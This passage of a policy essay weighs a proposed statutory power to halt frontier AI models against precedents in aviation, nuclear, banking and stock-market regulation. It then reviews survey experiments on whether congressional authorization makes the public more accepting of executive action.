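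China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019. The European Union's aviation safety agency issued *Suspension of Flight Operations* (EASA, 2019), which took effect on the evening of March 12. The FAA kept reaffirming that the plane was safe while dozens of countries acted, according to *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (Axios, 2019). The FAA grounded the plane on March 13. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reports that the acting administrator signed the order but President Trump announced it.

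The FAA's defense is that it waited for evidence. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites wreckage examined that same day and newly refined satellite data on the flight path, which together indicated "some similarities" between the crashes and a possible shared cause. This reasonably explains the three days between the second crash and the order, in which no other 737 MAX crashed. It does not excuse leaving the plane in service for the four months between the crashes, when the FAA had the same power and was still trying to understand the software. A statute that lets an official halt a dangerous product does little good if the official depends on the manufacturer to explain the danger.

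The FAA's order is a better model for procedure. It is about two pages long, and the agency filed it for publication by five o'clock on the day it took effect. It gives the legal basis, the evidence and the penalties, and explains how anyone with a substantial interest can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It let planes already in the air finish their flights and allowed permits for flights without passengers, such as those to a repair base. The government gave Anthropic far less in June 2026, and section 8 would not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order. The FAA's order weakens the argument that officials acting within days have no time to give public reasons.

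The order had no end date and was to last until the FAA administrator found it no longer necessary, which happened on November 18, 2020. The FAA then replaced it with an ordinary safety directive that required corrective work on each plane. Airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance before flying the planes again, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). A halt on an AI model could end the same way, with a public list of required repairs replacing the ban.

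### Reactors that close before the hearing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear plants in the United States. It can normally change or suspend a license only after the operator has had a chance to object. But *§ 2.202 Orders* in the Code of Federal Regulations allows it to make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires this, or if a violation was willful.

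The operator has 20 days to demand a hearing. It can also ask the presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must answer within five days, and the officer generally rules within 15, according to NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). The staff must show "adequate evidence", the same phrase that section 8 uses. An NRC board has explained this as reliable and substantial evidence that need not show that a claim is more likely true than false.

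The officer's review takes place inside the agency, so it is not an independent check, but it is much faster than the Secretary's decision under section 8, which can take 30 days from the request for a hearing. The officer cannot suspend the order while considering the challenge. Even if the officer rules for the operator, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide what to do.

The NRC used this power at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania without waiting for an accident. On March 24, 1987, it received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports initial findings that staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the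 Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the legal ground was that the commission no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

Reopening took far longer. The company had to submit a detailed plan before it could ask to restart, and the NRC had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order in April 1989, after the company had retrained the operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power and its share of a fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

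Section 8 is better on this point because it requires an order to state, from the start, the conditions for lifting it. But a Secretary might not be able to write useful conditions within days, since the NRC's staff took much longer to decide that the plant's management culture had changed.

### Banks and the removal of discretion

Hundreds of US savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Critics blamed regulators for not acting forcefully or in time. Time inconsistency helps explain the delays, because closing a weak bank causes an immediate, visible loss, while waiting leaves some hope that it will recover. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a system that gives officials less discretion as a bank weakens.

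The trigger is capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and the deposit insurance fund do. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sets out the steps:

- An undercapitalized bank, for example one whose total capital is below 8% of its assets as weighted by risk, must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. It cannot pay dividends, and the law limits its growth.
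- If that ratio falls below 6%, the regulator must take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss its managers.
- If the bank's tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, falls to 2% of total assets, the regulator has 90 days to put a receiver in charge, normally to sell the bank or wind it up.

In the last case, the regulator can take another action instead of appointing a receiver, but only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action would work better. This decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. After about nine months, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets a list of conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

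This mandate is more careful than the US law on military coups because it sets a deadline and requires the regulator to keep justifying any leniency. An AI law could similarly give an official a fixed number of days after an auditor's warning to halt a model or explain in writing why not.

Congress let bank regulators choose most of the capital levels, but it required the lowest one to be at least 2% of total assets and generally no more than 65% of the required minimum. Legislators could set a similar range for a computing threshold and let officials adjust the threshold within it without a vote.

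#### What the official reviews found

The system had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell below the capital thresholds between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Losses from the 25 banks that failed without entering the process were comparable as a share of assets.

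The comparison doesn't prove the law was useless. The banks that bypassed the process were generally larger, and regulators said it wasn't designed for such a steep economic decline. They also credited it with orderly closures and with encouraging banks to raise capital, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of failures.

But the GAO identified a flaw in using capital as the trigger. Bad loans and poor management usually appear well before capital falls, and by the time it does, a bank may be beyond saving. Regulators had noticed the trouble, as more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. They could have used their discretionary powers to intervene earlier, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the final days.

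The same thing happened in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Both had strong capital measures the year before, according to GAO's *After 2023 bank failures, here's our roadmap improving bank oversight*, so the thresholds did not require regulators to act. GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review, found that officials began preparing an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. The two failures may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) asked Congress to consider adding triggers based on factors such as poor management and exposure to interest rates. By February 2026, 15 years after GAO first recommended that regulators consider such triggers, Congress had not acted.

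When a bank's collapse costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, normally $50 million, the statute requires an inspector general to investigate how the regulator supervised the bank, generally within six months. Anyone can request the report. An AI law could require the same kind of inquiry after a disaster in which officials had the power to halt a model and did not use it.

### Markets that stop themselves

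US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. No official has to make or justify a finding before a halt takes effect. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

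In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days. On March 16 the index crossed the threshold at 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened, and trading resumed at 9:45:01. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges, a self-regulatory body and advisers from trading firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. The index also closed below the 7% line on three of the four days, and nobody can know how far it would have fallen without a pause.

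China dropped its stock market circuit breaker after four days in 2016 because critics blamed it for panic selling, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. Traders who see a halt approaching may rush to sell first. Similarly, an AI developer close to a known trigger might rush to release a model or publish its weights before officials could act.

The US rules also had to change with experience. The early versions set the trigger in points on the Dow Jones index, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to stop trading. The first halt, in October 1997, followed a drop of less than 5%. The exchanges later switched to percentage triggers and, as IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020) recounts, changed both the trigger levels and the index.

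### How far the comparison with AI holds

Anyone with the share prices can calculate the S&P 500, and accountants broadly agree on how to measure a bank's capital. Frontier AI has no comparable measure of danger. Training computation is a poor guide to it, and there is no accepted test score above which a model is too dangerous to use. An automatic halt based on danger would therefore be premature, and the bank failures suggest caution about relying on one even once a good measure exists.

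Regulators need less technical evidence to use a power that relies on judgment. The NRC closed Peach Bottom because of how the plant's staff behaved, without measuring any fault in the reactor. Officials could similarly halt an AI developer that ignored its own safety plan or hid test results. However, the NRC could act on a loss of confidence because the company held a license and had to keep giving the commission reason to trust it. Section 8 requires the government to find a catastrophic risk from the model itself, which is much harder to show.

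AI's lack of an accident record is a more serious difficulty. The FAA could compare two crashes of nearly identical planes, with wreckage and flight data from both. AI has had incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, but no series of disasters to show which warning signs matter. Officials therefore cannot estimate how many of their halts would be mistaken. They would also have trouble deciding when a model was safe to bring back. Engineers could trace the 737 MAX crashes to particular faults and test the repairs, but after one way around a model's safeguards is blocked, users may still find another.

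These gaps also affect legitimacy. In June 2026, there was no accepted way to test Anthropic's claim that other public models could do what Fable 5 could. Congress gave the FAA a vague trigger, but crash investigators in several countries could check the FAA's reasoning. If Congress gave an AI official an equally vague trigger, the public would have to take much more of that official's reasoning on trust.

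### Laws written before the records existed

Supporters of an AI law can reply that Congress also regulated the older fields before the evidence was mature. It passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when US passenger airlines had barely begun. In 1954 it let private companies run nuclear reactors under license, three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant started up. The rule allowing nuclear orders to take effect immediately dates from 1962, when only a few such plants were operating.

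The reply is good, partly because the laws helped create the records. The 1926 Act required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate air accidents and publish their causes. If Congress waited for a comparable record on AI before requiring anyone to keep one, it might wait indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports could start such a record.

Early regulators of aviation and nuclear power had more knowledge to work with than AI regulators do now. By 1926, people had more than 20 years of experience with airplane flights and crashes. By 1954, physicists had run reactors for over a decade and could measure radiation and predict much of a reactor's behavior. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what a new AI model will be able to do.

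Early aviation crashes each killed a few people, and regulators could improve the rules after every one. That method is unacceptable if a first AI accident might kill thousands. Nuclear power is the closer precedent, because its regulators could not wait for disasters either. Congress therefore required plants to get a license before they could run, and regulators could also close them. This precedent supports acting before the evidence is complete, but it supports licensing more strongly than relying on emergency halts alone.

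## Whether the public accepts executive action more when the legislature has approved it

When the evidence against an AI model is secret or hard to check, halting it depends partly on whether people will accept the decision without proof. A statute passed in advance might make them more willing to. Political scientists have tested a related question, whether Americans think less of a president's action when Congress has not approved it, with conflicting results. People disapproved of hypothetical politicians who promised to bypass Congress, but they cared much less about procedure when they knew which president was acting. These studies measure only perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision.

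### Imaginary candidates who bypass Congress

Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, surveyed about 1,700 US adults. Each respondent read about three hypothetical presidential candidates, with no party named. One wanted to let doctors at veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, one wanted tax breaks for corporations, and one wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. Respondents read either that the candidates would "work with Congress to pass a bill" or that they would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency". The researchers assigned these versions at random, so the difference between the groups should reflect the method, not the policy.

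| Policy | Loss of support for a candidate who would act alone | Loss of approval for how that candidate handled the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | 12 points | 19 points |
| Corporate tax breaks | 9 points | 12 points |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | 3 points (not statistically significant) | 6 points |

On every issue, respondents were also at least 19 points less likely to think that a candidate who would act alone respected the rule of law. Acting alone did not make the candidates look like stronger leaders either.

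The loss of approval was larger among people who agreed with the policy. For the troop deployment, it was 36 points greater among those who strongly favored more defense spending than among those who strongly opposed it. Reeves and Rogowski think supporters are the people who can restrain a president, because opponents already object to the policy itself. On this view, people who want dangerous models taken offline might be especially unhappy with a president who did it without Congress. But opponents may have rated the candidate so low that their ratings had little room to fall. Supporters may also prefer a law because the next president can easily undo an order.

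In a separate survey of 1,000 adults in 2015, Reeves and Rogowski asked about nine actions that past presidents had taken on their own. People who strongly disapproved of executive orders in general were less likely to approve of each action. The gap was 42 points for President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the action on the list that most resembles an order against a private company. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers didn't randomly assign these attitudes, and they asked about executive orders immediately before asking about the nine actions, which may have exaggerated the link.

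In June 2026, the realistic alternative to the order against Fable 5 was to leave the model online. Reeves and Rogowski (2022), in *Unilateral Inaction*, tested a comparison closer to this one. Across three policy areas, people reacted negatively when a president acted alone instead of keeping the status quo, even if they shared the president's views.

In *Respect the Process*, Chu and Williamson report experiments that found this reaction in both the United States and Egypt. Leaders lost approval for acting alone, even among supporters of their own party, partly because people thought leaving out the legislature violated proper democratic procedure. The loss was smaller when people knew that a majority supported the policy, so a president who ordered a popular halt alone might lose little approval.

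### Real presidents and party loyalty

Christenson and Kriner (2016), in *When it comes to executive actions*, found that when they asked about a real president, acting without Congress reduced public support very little. They told half their respondents that Barack Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation, and the other half that he was doing it alone. In the first group, 73% supported the cap, compared with 71% in the second, a statistically insignificant difference. Neither Democrats nor Republicans cared about the method, and an experiment on immigration policy gave the same result.

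In another experiment, respondents were reminded that Obama had bypassed Congress, then asked whether presidents should sometimes do so. Democrats strongly supported the idea and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it. Half the respondents also read that Obama had acted because Congress was gridlocked, which made independents more supportive but did not change the views of Democrats or Republicans. The full paper, *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), reports five such experiments in nationally representative surveys.

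The two teams measured slightly different things. Reeves and Rogowski asked people to rate a politician, while the student loan team asked about a policy, and someone can want a policy and still think less of a politician who bypassed Congress to get it. The invented candidates also had no party, so respondents had little to judge them by except the policy and the method. Reeves and Rogowski suggest another explanation, which is that presidents avoid acting alone when they expect a backlash, so studies of their real actions will tend to miss it.

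That objection to studying past orders is reasonable, but anyone who hears about a halt on an AI model will know who is president, and many will have an opinion about the company. Christenson and Kriner's experiments are therefore probably the better guide to the public's first reaction, which would depend mostly on people's party and on whether they wanted the model stopped.

Congress can still reduce public support for a president's action afterward by raising constitutional or policy objections, the same researchers found in a companion paper summarized in Boston University's *Profs Kriner & Christenson on Unilateral Action in AJPS*. A statute on halting AI models would make the constitutional objection harder to argue, though members could still say that the evidence did not meet the statute's conditions for a halt. Since few people would know about the statute, prior authorization might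 help public acceptance mainly by weakening the constitutional objection.

### Emergencies and military force

An AI halt would probably come during an emergency, when people may care less about procedure. In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) tested this by surveying more than 8,000 US adults on March 30, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked about 11 possible measures, such as banning travel between states and detaining infected people who refused to quarantine. Half the respondents read that "President Trump signed an executive order" and half read that "President Trump and Republicans in Congress passed a law".

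Public support was almost the same whether a policy was imposed by executive order or approved by the legislature. The largest gap was five points, for requiring companies to make medical supplies at set prices, and the executive order had more support. People in places with more cases or deaths were no more tolerant of executive orders than anyone else. Party and ideology predicted support much better.

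This experiment is the closest of these to an AI emergency, but it may understate what a statute could add. The researchers worded both versions to suggest support from Republicans, the president's own party, to separate the effect of the method from that of party signals. A law backed by both parties might reassure people because the other side had agreed to it, but the experiment did not test this. The survey also had no comparison group outside the pandemic, so it cannot show that the emergency removed the penalty.

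Americans have long told pollsters that they want Congress involved in decisions about war. IGC (2026), a brief that combines decades of surveys, notes that in 1980, 63% of respondents to a Gallup poll said President Carter should have consulted Congress before attempting a military operation. It is less clear how much a lack of congressional approval reduces support for a particular use of force.

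Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 1*, surveyed about 1,000 internet users on when the United States would be justified in using force against an unnamed country. If that country attempted a military strike, 47.2% said force would be justified with authorization from Congress. Lack of authorization lowered that share by 4.3 points. If the country had only taken steps to initiate a strike, lack of authorization lowered the share who said force would be justified by 8.2 points.

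Authorization therefore seemed to matter less when the danger was closer. If AI is similar, approval from Congress would add little public support for a halt meant to stop an attack within hours, and more for one based on a distant risk or renewed after several months. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Of the people offered the survey, 77% opted out, and almost a third of those who answered the question said that none of the listed actions, including an attempted strike, would justify force. Anderson and Reiss doubt that so many Americans are pacifists and suspect that some picked that answer to finish quickly.

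### Polls on government control of AI

Polls in 2026 found broad support for government oversight of AI, but they mostly measured support for something more general than a power to halt a model. In late June, about two weeks after the order against Fable 5, News Radio 96.7's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced models. That phrase could describe voluntary testing, which the president had already ordered, or a license that officials can refuse. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported in October that a vast majority favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. This is closer to licensing, but it doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails.

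Many people also want AI development to slow down. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In another poll, half of voters said the same (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). The two polls questioned different groups, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that opinion changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which fits a temporary halt better than a permanent ban.

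In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control. They don't necessarily all support a government power to order a halt, since control by a company's own engineers is also human control. The same poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI. If people distrust both parties, approval by Congress may not make them much more willing to accept a halt.

None of these figures measures support for letting an official take away a model that people already use. Someone who favors safety benchmarks may feel differently when a tool they rely on at work disappears on a Friday afternoon, as Fable 5 did. Pollsters would learn more by telling respondents about that disruption, which official would decide, and what evidence the official would need.

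### A vote on the policy and a power granted years earlier

Most of the experiments compared the executive acting alone with Congress passing a bill that contained the policy itself. An order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would fit neither case, because Congress would have approved only the power to issue it. People might see the order as carrying out a law and accept it as they would a vote in Congress. Or they might see it as the administration acting alone, especially if the news mentioned the order but not the statute.

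Older authorizations can lose public support. VOP's *Authorization for Use of Force / Arms Sales*, a 2022 survey of 2,702 registered voters, found bipartisan support for ending the 2001 authorization for the use of military force. It also found bipartisan support for cutting off funding after 60 days for military operations that a president starts alone, unless Congress votes to continue them. Voters may have disliked the wars more than the age of the law, but their support for the 60-day limit suggests that requiring Congress to vote on renewing an AI halt could be popular.

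None of the experiments above tested a halt on an AI model, so they don't show how much prior authorization would help in that case. A direct test could tell every respondent that officials had taken the same model offline for the same reason, but vary the legal basis. One group would read that Congress had passed a law for such cases the previous year, a second that it had done so ten years earlier, a third that officials had used an old law written for another purpose, and a fourth that Congress had voted on this model. Half of each group could read that the president was a Democrat, and the other half that the president was a Republican.

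Such a study would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a 12-point difference between two groups takes about 270 people in each. Detecting a four-point difference, about the size of the smaller effect that Anderson and Reiss found, takes about 2,450 in each, or nearly 10,000 across all four groups. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could easily miss an effect that small.

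The test should also ask about more than support for the halt. It could ask separately whether the halt was a good idea, whether the government had the right to order it, and whether the company ought to obey. Braman, in *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, gave students and online workers an invented news article about a proposed executive action, and varied what experts said about whether the president had the constitutional authority to take it. Participants judged the action's desirability differently from its legitimacy.

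### Popular measures that were wrong

Even an experiment that found a large effect would show only what people accept. In the pandemic survey, 36% of respondents supported delaying the November 2020 election, and 32% supported dissolving Congress until its members' safety could be guaranteed. Dissolving Congress would have removed the body that gives such decisions their democratic authority, even if 70% had supported it.

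The internment of Japanese Americans is a harder case because both the public and Congress supported it. Lowande and Rogowski note that a plurality of Americans supported President Roosevelt's order, and that Congress almost unanimously passed a law to enforce it. By 2015, only 19% of respondents in Reeves and Rogowski's survey approved of the internment. The order was equally unjust in 1942, so neither its popularity nor the vote in Congress could have made it right.

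A developer would have to obey a lawful order to halt even if polls showed that most of the public opposed it. American polls also leave out people abroad, including the British users who lost access to Fable 5.

Public acceptance has more moral weight when people know the facts and can object freely. If people had seen the evidence against a model, heard the developer's reply and still thought the procedure fair, that would be some reason to believe it was. The public had not seen the evidence against Fable 5, so a poll taken during the June halt could have measured little more than how much people trusted the administration or Anthropic.
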